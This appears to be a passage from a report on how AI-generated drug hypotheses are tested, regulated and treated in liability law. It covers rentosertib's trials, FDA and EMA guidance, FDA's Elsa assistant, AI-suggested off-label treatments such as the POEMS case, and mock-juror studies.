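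The origin of the idea matters mainly at the start, when the sponsor has to justify testing the drug. For the diabetes tablet, the sponsor would have to cite the cell experiment, the dose that reaches muscle and the earlier failed trial.

As in local responsibility with a guarantor, each person answers for a part of the submission and the sponsor answers for the whole. Both arrangements can fail, as the Duke trials did, when everyone assumes someone else has checked the model.

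### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

The best-known test of these rules on an AI-generated hypothesis is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason, and many patients die within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI system to look for a protein that a drug could act on, and the system proposed the enzyme TNIK. Generative AI then designed rentosertib, first called INS018_055, to block TNIK.

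The company has heavily promoted the drug's AI origin. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the research, describes the target and the drug design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". That fairly describes where the ideas came from, but people still chose the disease, made the molecules and ran the experiments.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the 2024 paper on the discovery, reports that the drug reduced scarring in several organs in animals. The work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development. In a Phase 1 trial, 78 healthy people took the drug or a placebo, and a separate Phase 1 trial in China gave similar results on safety and how the body processes the drug. Because the volunteers were healthy, the trials could not test whether blocking TNIK helps patients.

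The Phase 2a trial, in China, was the first real test in patients with the disease. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients to 12 weeks of 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or placebo. Patients could continue their standard medicines. The trial mainly assessed safety. During treatment, 15 of the 18 patients on 60 mg had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 12 of the 17 on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) also mentions low potassium.

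The lung results attracted more attention. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that blood markers of scarring also fell in the 60 mg group.

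These figures come from only 35 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the change was 10.9 to 185.9 mL on the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL on placebo. Based on a rough calculation from those intervals, the difference between the groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three dose groups, and the best of three is more likely to look good by chance than a single group chosen in advance.

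The investigators were appropriately cautious and called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients, as quoted in AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Insilico Medicine (2026) called the Phase 2a results positive when it announced the next trial, and its opening summary gave the 98.4 mL gain without the placebo figure.

The Phase 3 trial should be much more informative. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) calls its design "surprisingly traditional". For 52 weeks, 320 patients over 40 will take either rentosertib or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors will know which. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, said the company's fastest projects had taken 9 to 18 months to produce a candidate drug, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The first patient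 received a dose on September 9, 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if the trial goes well.

| Step | Claim | Who vouched for it | What replaced trust in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Blocking TNIK reduces scarring | The scientists who signed the 2024 paper | Experiments in cells and animals |
| Molecule | INS018_055 blocks TNIK and can work as a drug | The same scientists | Laboratory tests and animal studies |
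| Phase 1 | Healthy people tolerate the drug | Insilico as sponsor, and the investigators | Trials in volunteers, 78 of them in the main one |
| Phase 2a | Patients tolerate it for 12 weeks | Insilico and the investigators | A placebo-controlled trial in 71 patients |
| Phase 3 | It slows the loss of lung function over a year | Nobody yet | A placebo-controlled trial in 320 patients, now under way |

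The doctors in the Phase 2a trial didn't need to know why an AI system had picked TNIK. They could rely on the animal studies and the Phase 1 results, and their own trial could have shown that the idea was wrong. This is the strongest practical support for the view that testing matters, regardless of where a hypothesis came from.

If the Phase 3 trial fails, the result will show that this drug at this dose does not help these patients, but not whether the AI system chose the wrong target or designed a poor molecule for the right one. The sponsor will have to explain the failure either way. In this case the sponsor also built the AI system, so it has the records it would need to investigate.

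### When AI output is the evidence

Burger's distinction between AI output that people test and AI output that they treat as evidence also applies to clinical trials. For a rare disease, a sponsor may struggle to find enough patients, and giving half of them a placebo may seem cruel. The sponsor could instead give everyone the drug and use a model to predict what would have happened without it. A trial can refute the idea that a drug works, but it may be unable to expose a faulty simulated control group.

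Suppose a sponsor gives the diabetes tablet to 60 people with the wasting disease. Over a year, they lose an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale of muscle strength. A model trained on the records of earlier patients predicts that they would have lost 10 points untreated, so the tablet seems to have saved 4. But those earlier patients had no physiotherapy, and people who have it now lose only 6 points without any drug. The tablet does nothing, but the trial can't show this because everyone in it took the tablet. If 30 of the 60 had taken a placebo, they would have lost about 6 points too, and the sponsor would have seen that the tablet didn't help.

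The model therefore needs its own evidence before anyone relies on the trial.

The same kind of model can be used more safely in a trial that keeps its randomised placebo group. In PROCOVA, a method from the company Unlearn, a model predicts each patient's outcome from measurements taken before treatment, and the statisticians adjust for that prediction when they compare the groups. If the model is poor, the trial gains little precision, but patients are still assigned at random, so a bad prediction doesn't favour either group. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, accepted the method in 2022.

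AI output can also serve as evidence of safety. Shroff (2026), in *AI Roundup*, reports that FDA is reviewing an AI tool that predicts whether a drug will injure the liver. Rentosertib caused liver problems in some patients, which doctors found through monitoring. If a sponsor relied on such a tool and monitored patients less, an injury the tool failed to predict could go unnoticed.

Such uses are already common. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. In *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, Henderson reports that about 29 applications included AI in 2019 and more than 100 in 2021, but warns that counting methods vary too much for these figures to be precise.

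### FDA's seven steps

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is about AI output of this kind. Its aim is credibility, meaning justified trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use. A model can be credible for one purpose and not for another. FDA sets out seven steps, which the sponsor of the muscle trial could apply to its simulated control group:

1. **Define the question of interest.** The sponsor asks how much strength these patients would have lost without the tablet.
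2. **Define the context of use.** The sponsor states exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will be used with it. Here, the model's predictions are the only comparison.
3. **Assess the model risk.** The sponsor judges how much depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The sponsor describes the model, the data behind it and how it will test the model on separate data.
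5. **Carry out the plan.** FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with it first.
6. **Document the results.** The report includes any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.** If it is not, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use.

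Step 3 assesses model risk, which determines how demanding the remaining steps should be. Model risk combines influence, which is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and consequence, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, however the sponsor reached that decision.

In one of FDA's two invented examples, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. A sponsor wants to use a model to decide who can safely go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because someone could have the reaction at home. The model risk is therefore high.

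Drug B is an injection sold in vials, and an AI camera system checks that each vial contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, which makes the model's influence low. FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

The simulated control group is more like Drug A. Its influence is high, and a mistake could put thousands of people on a useless drug for a serious disease. Adding 20 patients on placebo would lower the influence but not the consequence, so the sponsor would still have to take the model seriously, much as the vial manufacturer does.

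Step 4 addresses several of the faults that undermined the enzyme and tumour studies. FDA wants test data that are independent of the data used to build the model, for example from a different trial or health system, and an explanation of any overlap. It also wants to know how people labelled the training data. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together. That is sensible, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

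The company seeking approval (the sponsor) makes the first estimate of its model's risk, which is the weak point of this process. A sponsor that rates its model as low-risk may only have to describe it briefly. In some cases, the sponsor can keep the credibility report and give it to FDA only on request. FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss these judgements early, but "should" in its guidance means only that something is recommended.

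The guidance is also still a draft. Comments closed in April 2025, and no final version appears in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists new drug guidances through October 20, 2026. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that FDA's drug centre now also plans guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical trials. Later documents may refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term FDA now uses in its official documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. The change follows an executive order and does not mean that the models are different.

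### Why drug discovery is left out

FDA states that the guidance does not cover AI in drug discovery, but gives no reason. FDA probably excluded discovery because a discovery model's output is not evidence that a drug works. FDA never had to decide whether the system that proposed TNIK was reliable, because the application for rentosertib will depend on what happened to patients.

EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines treats most discovery work as low-risk, roughly on the grounds that the sponsor usually bears most of the loss when a discovery model performs badly. That is true when a target fails in mice, but less so when it fails in Phase 3, after hundreds of patients have taken the drug for a year and given up the chance to join another trial.

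The exclusion would not apply if the sponsor of the diabetes tablet used the agent's predictions to justify skipping an animal safety study. The predictions would then support a regulatory decision, and FDA lists reducing animal studies among the uses the guidance covers. The guidance could therefore cover a model's use in showing that a drug is safe even though it excludes the same model's use in suggesting the drug.

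Leaving out discovery also becomes harder to defend if FDA requires fewer trials. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a revised draft guidance from June 2026 explains when a sponsor may rely on "one scientifically rigorous" trial. But the legal standard has not changed, and Arnold & Porter notes that FDA has already approved many drugs on a single trial with confirmatory evidence.

Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a useful drug and a 2.5% chance of making a useless one look helpful:

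| Share of drugs entering final trials that work | Share of approved drugs that work, after one successful trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | More than 99% |

As with laboratory experiments, one successful trial is much weaker evidence than two when most of the candidates are useless. Confirmatory evidence reduces the problem, provided it does not come from the AI system that proposed the drug. FDA could also address it without regulating discovery, by asking a sponsor that relies on one trial how it chose the drug and how many others it tried.

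### European rules and the joint principles

EMA's reflection paper covers discovery. If results from AI-assisted discovery become part of the evidence for a medicine, EMA expects the sponsor to meet its standards for non-clinical work. The company applying for approval must ensure that the models and data it uses are fit for purpose. EMA pays most attention to uses that put patients at high risk or have a large effect on its decisions. In late-stage trials, the company should fix and document its model before seeing the results, so that the model cannot keep learning while it produces the evidence.

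Although the two agencies' scopes differ, in practice both expect a company to justify a model if its output is in the submission, but not if the model only supplied an idea. But Henderson advises companies not to assume that FDA will always exclude discovery tools.

On January 14, 2026, the agencies published ten joint principles for using AI to generate evidence "across all phases of the drug product life cycle" (FDA, 2026). They include a clear context of use, good records of where data came from, testing in proportion to risk and continued monitoring of a model once it is in use. The principles are not binding and do not change the sponsor's legal duties.

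The EU's AI Act is binding, but it exempts AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Software built only to find drug targets probably qualifies. A general chatbot does not, even if a biologist uses it only for research, because its maker built it for many purposes. The exemption covers only the AI Act, so a sponsor that tests the resulting drug on people in the EU must still follow the law on clinical trials.

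| Document | Drug discovery | Who has to justify the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2025 | Excluded | The sponsor, for AI output used as evidence | Draft, not binding |
| EMA reflection paper, 2024 | Included, usually low-risk | The company applying for approval | Final, not binding |
| Joint principles, 2026 | Relevant where AI generates evidence | No one in particular | Final, not binding |
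| EU AI Act | Exempt if the AI is only for research | Mainly the maker, where the Act applies | Law |

The current rules give little support to people who want AI makers to share responsibility. Under the AI Act, the maker of a specialised drug-discovery system may have no duties, and drug regulators deal with the sponsor. A sponsor that buys such a system should require the maker, by contract, to supply records and answer questions, because no regulator will impose that requirement.

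A model that decides which trial participants can go home, as in the Drug A example, might count as a medical device, and separate rules for devices would then apply to its maker. FDA mentions this possibility but leaves it to other guidance.

### AI tools inside FDA

Regulators have begun to use AI themselves. FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a language model, in June 2025, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that FDA later gave all staff a fourth version. According to the industry news site PharmaVoice, staff use Elsa to write and summarise reports, such as by condensing a company's years of submissions or the industry's comments on a proposal. In December 2025, FDA also announced plans for AI agents to support pre-approval reviews, inspections and administrative work.

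Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official named as a contact on the January 2025 draft guidance, now advises drug companies. She told PharmaVoice that she did not believe FDA used Elsa for final decisions. She said Elsa draws on a defined set of trusted documents to reduce invented answers. In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist.

An AI-generated summary can influence a reviewer's decision. Suppose a reviewer of a future application for rentosertib asks Elsa to summarise the liver results for 320 patients, and the summary omits two serious injuries. The reviewer signs the review and would have to defend it, but she can do so only if she has also read the patients' records. If she hasn't, she is in much the same position as the lead researcher who relied on the agent's forty references.

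Errors that make a drug look safer are also less likely to come to light. If Elsa's summary omits a real safety problem, the company benefits from the mistake, and patients cannot see the summary. If the summary instead includes a false problem and FDA refuses approval, the company will see the reason and has a strong incentive to object. FDA therefore needs to check summaries most carefully when they make a drug look safer.

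FDA could start by applying its own framework to Elsa. Summarising injuries in a trial is a higher-consequence task than summarising industry comments, and Elsa's influence on it depends on how much of the original data the reviewer reads. FDA would then test reviewers and Elsa together, as it asks sponsors to do with their models, perhaps by giving reviewers old applications with known safety problems.

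Outsiders cannot tell how much of this FDA does already. Fakhouri said FDA is still not open enough about how it uses AI, and that companies could prepare better submissions if they knew. Patients and doctors have at least as much reason to want the information. FDA already publishes much of its scientific review of each new drug it approves. It could state there which parts a reviewer summarised or drafted with AI, and whether the reviewer checked them against the original data.

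## Who answers when a patient is treated on an AI-derived idea

The FDA reviews a sponsor's evidence before a drug goes on sale, but it does not control how doctors prescribe the drug afterwards. If a doctor prescribed the diabetes tablet off-label for muscle wasting, no sponsor or ethics board would be involved. The doctor alone would have to decide whether one experiment on cells was enough reason to prescribe it.

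### How an untested idea reaches a patient

Off-label prescribing is the quickest route, but it works only for drugs already on sale. If an AI system suggests an unapproved drug, a seriously ill patient may be able to get it through expanded access, which FDA allows when no comparable treatment exists and the patient cannot join a trial. Since 2018, the US Right to Try Act has also let people with life-threatening diseases take, without FDA's permission, some drugs that have passed Phase 1.

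Doctors learn more from a single-patient trial, in which one person switches between the drug and a placebo in random order, ideally without the patient or doctor knowing which is being taken. In a trial with five pairs of periods, a patient taking a drug that had no effect would still do better on it in all five pairs about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The method suits drugs that work within days and wear off quickly. It would not suit the muscle-wasting disease, because muscle lost during a placebo period might never come back.

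These are the main requirements in the United States:

| Route | Who must agree | What the doctor must tell the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Off-label prescribing | The doctor | The main risks, benefits and alternatives, but usually not that the use is off-label |
| Expanded access for one patient | The doctor, the drug's maker, FDA, and an ethics board or one of its members | That the drug is investigational, with its risks and the alternatives, in writing |
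| Right to Try | The doctor and the drug's maker | Enough for written consent, which the law does not define in detail |
| Single-patient trial | The doctor, an ethics board if the trial counts as research, and sometimes FDA | That some periods will be on placebo, in random order |
| Patient's own request | A doctor willing to prescribe | Whatever the chosen route requires |

None of these rules specifically requires a doctor to tell a patient that an AI system proposed the treatment, though some states, such as Texas, now make doctors disclose certain uses of AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons said patients should know when AI is involved, particularly if following or rejecting its advice could change the outcome.

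The patient needs to hear that the diabetes tablet kept cells alive in a dish, that an earlier trial failed, that nobody knows whether it helps people with his disease, and that his kidneys make it riskier for him. Hearing that an AI suggested the tablet would tell him very little, but it is still worth mentioning because he may otherwise assume that the idea came from doctors who had seen the tablet work.

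### The man with POEMS syndrome

The best-known patient treated on an AI system's suggestion is Joseph Coates. He has POEMS syndrome, a rare disorder in which abnormal plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, damage the nerves and other organs. According to *Clinician Recognition* (2025) from Valley Medical Center, the hospital that treated him, he was 37 and had advanced disease when he arrived. Several treatments did not work, fluid collected around his heart, and other organs began to fail.

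In 2024, Coates came into contact with David Fajgenbaum of the University of Pennsylvania. Fajgenbaum had searched for an off-label drug for his own rare illness, Castleman disease, and later co-founded Every Cure. His model compares approved drugs with diseases that lack good treatments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the model matched Coates with a drug that doctors commonly use for multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells. Penn Medicine's *From No Hope to a Life Saved by Artificial Intelligence* describes the final treatment as a combination.

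Coates's oncologist, Wayne Gao, then had to decide whether to give an unproven treatment to a man whose heart and kidneys might not withstand it. Gao went ahead, and Coates improved enough to have a stem cell transplant and went into remission.

Coates recovered, but his recovery is weak evidence that the model found a treatment for POEMS, partly because he also had a transplant. Cleveland Clinic reports that in the largest series of POEMS patients who had a transplant, more than 90% of 59 responded, and 75% were alive without their disease getting worse five years later. The drugs may have saved Coates by making him well enough for a transplant, but the transplant could account for much of his recovery afterward.

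The suggestion was also close to existing practice. Cleveland Clinic lists several myeloma drugs that doctors already combine for POEMS patients who cannot have a transplant. OncoDaily's *Myeloma Paper of the Day, June 21st, suggested by Robert Orlowski* (2025) summarises a series in which patients with resistant POEMS received one of two newer myeloma antibodies, and eight of the 13 (62%) improved. It is therefore not very surprising when a POEMS patient gets better on a myeloma drug after other treatments have failed. Castleman disease can also occur with POEMS, so Fajgenbaum may have been able to suggest something similar without the model.

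The biggest problem is that nobody hears about the other patients. Suppose doctors give useless AI-suggested drugs to 50 people who are as ill as Coates was, and 5% of such patients recover for other reasons. On average, two or three would recover, and the chance of at least one recovery is about 92%. Newspapers would report a recovery but not the other cases. To judge the model, a doctor would need to know how many patients were treated on its suggestions and what happened to all of them. In February 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Every Cure's successes had so far been individual patients.

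An AI-suggested drug can be tested properly and quickly when there are enough patients. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19. The British RECOVERY trial later randomly assigned more than 8,000 hospital patients to receive it or not, and 12% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. No single patient's recovery could have shown a difference that small. POEMS is too rare for a trial of that size, but several hospitals could still pool their results.

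### Other patients

Another of Fajgenbaum's cases has somewhat better evidence. A patient with a severe form of Castleman disease was about to enter hospice care when Fajgenbaum and Luke Chen, the patient's doctor in Vancouver, decided to try a TNF inhibitor, which blocks an inflammatory signal. Penn Medicine reports that this was the first use of the drug in this disease and that the patient was almost two years into remission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, people already knew that the drug affected certain genes and that the disease involved them, but nobody had made the connection. The doctors had that biological reason as well as the model's ranking, and there was no transplant to confuse the result.

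Two Mayo Clinic doctors in Minnesota used an AI model to look for a treatment for Jorie Kraus, a toddler with DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome. About 300 people are known to have this genetic disorder, which delays movement and learning. Delayed Gratification's *A new hope* describes how the model searched thousands of existing drugs for any that might raise the level of the protein Jorie lacks. It found seven candidates, and the doctors chose clonazepam, an old epilepsy drug that reaches the brain. Jorie soon took her first steps, and within days she was babbling.

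Even toddlers who are late to walk can learn without drugs, but a change that fast suggests the drug may have helped. A single-patient trial might be possible in a case like this, although a child who has learned to walk may keep walking on a placebo, and doctors have to withdraw clonazepam slowly. The story spread before anyone could run a trial. Rob Galloway, an emergency doctor in Brighton whose two-year-old daughter has the same syndrome, saw Jorie in a television clip and wanted to know how to get the drug for his own child. A parent without medical training would be less able to weigh the evidence, and clonazepam can cause sedation and dependence.

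Some patients do the searching themselves. In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, a man with AL amyloidosis, another plasma cell disorder, describes how his AI agents reviewed his biopsy results and found a genetic change that can make the disease sensitive to the drug venetoclax. He took the information to specialists. Some major cancer centres already used venetoclax off-label for such patients, so the agents had identified an existing practice missing from his standard treatment plan, not generated a new hypothesis.

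Published accounts of AI-suggested drugs mostly describe successes, since hospitals have little reason to announce that a dying patient died despite taking one. In the best-documented bad outcome, the patient acted without a doctor. A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet, consulted ChatGPT, and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what responses he had received.

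*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medicines because of it. It also cites a study in which nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers about drugs were wrong or incomplete. That study tested an early version, and current models probably do much better. But as chatbots improve, more people may act on their answers without asking anyone.

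### Malpractice

When a treatment goes wrong, the patient's usual claim is malpractice. The patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances, and that this caused harm. AI changes the doctor's position less than one might expect. According to HealthExec's summary of their analysis, the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues conclude that a doctor is at risk of liability when a departure from standard care harms the patient, whether the doctor was following AI advice or rejecting it.

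An AI-generated hypothesis about treatment is almost never standard care, so a doctor who acts on one is in the riskier position, though the risk varies a lot. If Coates had died, experts could have testified that doctors already used myeloma drugs for his disease, and it would have been hard to prove that the treatment killed him, because his organs were already failing. The doctor who prescribes the diabetes tablet would have no established practice to point to, and her patient might otherwise have lived for years. If he had bad kidneys and she didn't check the dose, she would be negligent whether the idea came from an AI system, a colleague or a textbook.

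Etkin and Joralemon argue that doctors may soon have a duty to ask patients whether they have taken a chatbot's advice. Asking would take seconds. Hospital accreditation rules already call for staff to ask about every medicine and supplement a patient takes, but not about drugs the patient has stopped or is thinking of taking. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors that they cite, 29% said no patient had ever mentioned using AI.

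*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that as some AI tools become standard, a doctor could also be negligent for not using one that would have prevented an error. That is plausible for software that spots bleeding on a brain scan, but it makes little sense for a ranked list of untested drugs, most of which don't work.

### Hospitals and developers

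A hospital can be liable for the negligence of doctors it employs and for its own carelessness, such as buying a model without checking that it works on patients like those the hospital treats. Stanford HAI points out that tools with a person in the loop may lead to more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because lawyers can link the error to the person who used the tool. It adds that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a good, understandable one, because it is harder to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

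Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a drug company that has properly warned doctors of a risk does not also have to warn patients, because the doctor is expected to judge what the warning means for each patient. Etkin and Joralemon think this might also protect an AI developer whose system advises doctors, but not one whose chatbot advises patients directly.

The doctrine fits AI poorly even when a doctor stands between the developer and the patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that the doctrine assumes the doctor is better placed than the patient to evaluate the product. If a language model invents evidence fluently, the doctor is less able than the developer to detect this.

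Courts have begun to treat chatbots as products. In May 2025, a federal court allowed design-defect claims against Character Technologies over a teenager's death to proceed, despite the company's terms of service. The case did not concern medical advice, and it settled before an appeal, which limits its value as a precedent.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and AI systems and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business. *Beyond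 Automation* cautions that the directive's effect depends heavily on how each country implements it, and that product liability and professional negligence remain separate claims.

It is unclear what would count as a defect in a system that proposes hypotheses. An agent that suggests 20 drugs for laboratory testing is working properly even if 19 of them fail. A patient harmed by one of the failures would have a better claim if the company had advertised the list as treatment advice. The maker of the diabetes tablet would probably avoid liability too, because it never recommended the tablet for muscle disease.

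### When software counts as a medical device

US law excludes some software for doctors from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from FDA's device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version published three weeks earlier, explains the four conditions that software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
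2. It works from medical information, such as patient records, published studies or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the Senate health committee's chairman, thought the guidance's 2022 version imposed conditions that the law did not. FDA now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

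A ranked list of old drugs for a rare disease resembles the "prioritized list" of treatment options that FDA accepts under the third condition. The second condition is a bigger obstacle, because FDA expects information that the medical community accepts or that somebody has independently verified, and an untested prediction from a knowledge graph seems to be neither. A system that read a child's genetic sequence directly would also fail the first condition, because FDA counts sequences as patterns.

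Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients counts as a medical device, although the FDA does not enforce its rules against some lower-risk products. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the definition of a device depends on the maker's intended use.

The fourth condition matters most for responsibility. FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the underlying data and the results of validation studies in plain language, and that the software point out missing information. This lets doctors review a suggestion but does not ensure that they do. A busy doctor with automation bias may accept the top suggestion without reading the explanation. If the software is not a device, FDA will not have reviewed it either, so that doctor may be the only check.

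### How jurors assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI advice affects blame, though not always as lawyers expect. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a study of 2,000 American adults, each of whom read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended a standard or non-standard drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that participants judged doctors more favourably when they had accepted the advice. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended standard care, but participants also supported doctors who had followed its advice to give a non-standard dose of a chemotherapy drug.

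That result is more favorable to doctors than the legal analysis by Price and colleagues. Both could be right, because a real jury hears experts explain the standard of care, and one of the researchers stressed that liability depends on such testimony. Giving an unusual dose of a known cancer drug also departs less from usual practice than giving a diabetes tablet for muscle disease.

A later study asked about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

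| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It had also missed the problem | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| It had found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It had also missed the problem, and they learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

A doctor who overrules a correct AI system looks worse to jurors than one who makes the same mistake when the system also makes it. Telling jurors the system's error rate helped the radiologist, presumably because they could see that even a good system misses some cases. If a developer publishes no error rate, doctors can't use that defence.

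The way a doctor uses AI also seems to affect how readily they are blamed for an error. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a 2026 experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors, again about a missed brain bleed. The jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who read it only once. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts and does not show whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed. Even so, the result supports having doctors record their own view before they see the AI's.

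*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* (2025) warns that after a bad outcome, juries may punish doctors who accepted the AI's advice as well as those who overruled it. The experiments partly support this, since many participants blamed the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake. None involved a doctor who tried an AI-generated hypothesis on a patient with no standard treatment.

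### Whether the doctor should carry the responsibility

The case for holding the doctor responsible is that she makes the final decision, can refuse the treatment, and knows things the system's maker cannot, such as the patient's kidney function and other prescriptions. The patient also needs someone he can question. The surgeons in the focus groups generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs, though some wanted to share it when they had followed the AI's instructions properly.

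*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls the idea that AI systems only advise doctors a legal fiction. It argues that doctors are unlikely to catch most of the systems' errors in daily practice, especially if their hospital has told them that the system performs better than they do. McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* likewise argues that it is unrealistic to expect doctors to know when to trust AI and when to override it. Blaming the doctor for every error would also shield the company that sold the system from responsibility.

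This objection is much stronger for routine tools than for AI-generated hypotheses. A radiologist reads scan after scan and cannot investigate each AI result. A doctor considering the diabetes tablet for one patient has time to ask a pharmacologist, as the lead researcher has, and to judge whether evidence from cells is enough. It seems fair to hold her responsible for that judgement, for choosing a safe dose and for telling the patient the truth, but not for a study that the laboratory invented or a trial omitted from the company's database without notice.

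Sharing the risk with those who profit is hard in drug repurposing, because old tablets are cheap and often out of patent, and Every Cure, which suggests new uses for them, is a non-profit organisation. If every suggestion exposed it to large compensation claims, it might stop making them, and patients with neglected diseases would lose the most. A commercial company that charges hospitals for treatment suggestions has a weaker case for being spared such claims.

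No-fault compensation would avoid some of this by paying injured patients from a common fund, without a court deciding whether the doctor, hospital or developer was to blame. New Zealand already compensates people for treatment injuries this way. Commercial developers could contribute to the fund in proportion to their sales, but a careless developer would then pay no more than a careful one unless the fund adjusted its charges. Injury is also hard to define when the patient was already dying, because a drug that fails to help has not necessarily done harm.

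The organisation behind a model can collect results from everyone who follows the model's suggestions, which no individual doctor can do. Gao saw one patient with POEMS recover. If Every Cure asked each doctor to report back, including when a patient died or stopped the drug, the next oncologist could learn how many people had tried the combination and how many it had helped.
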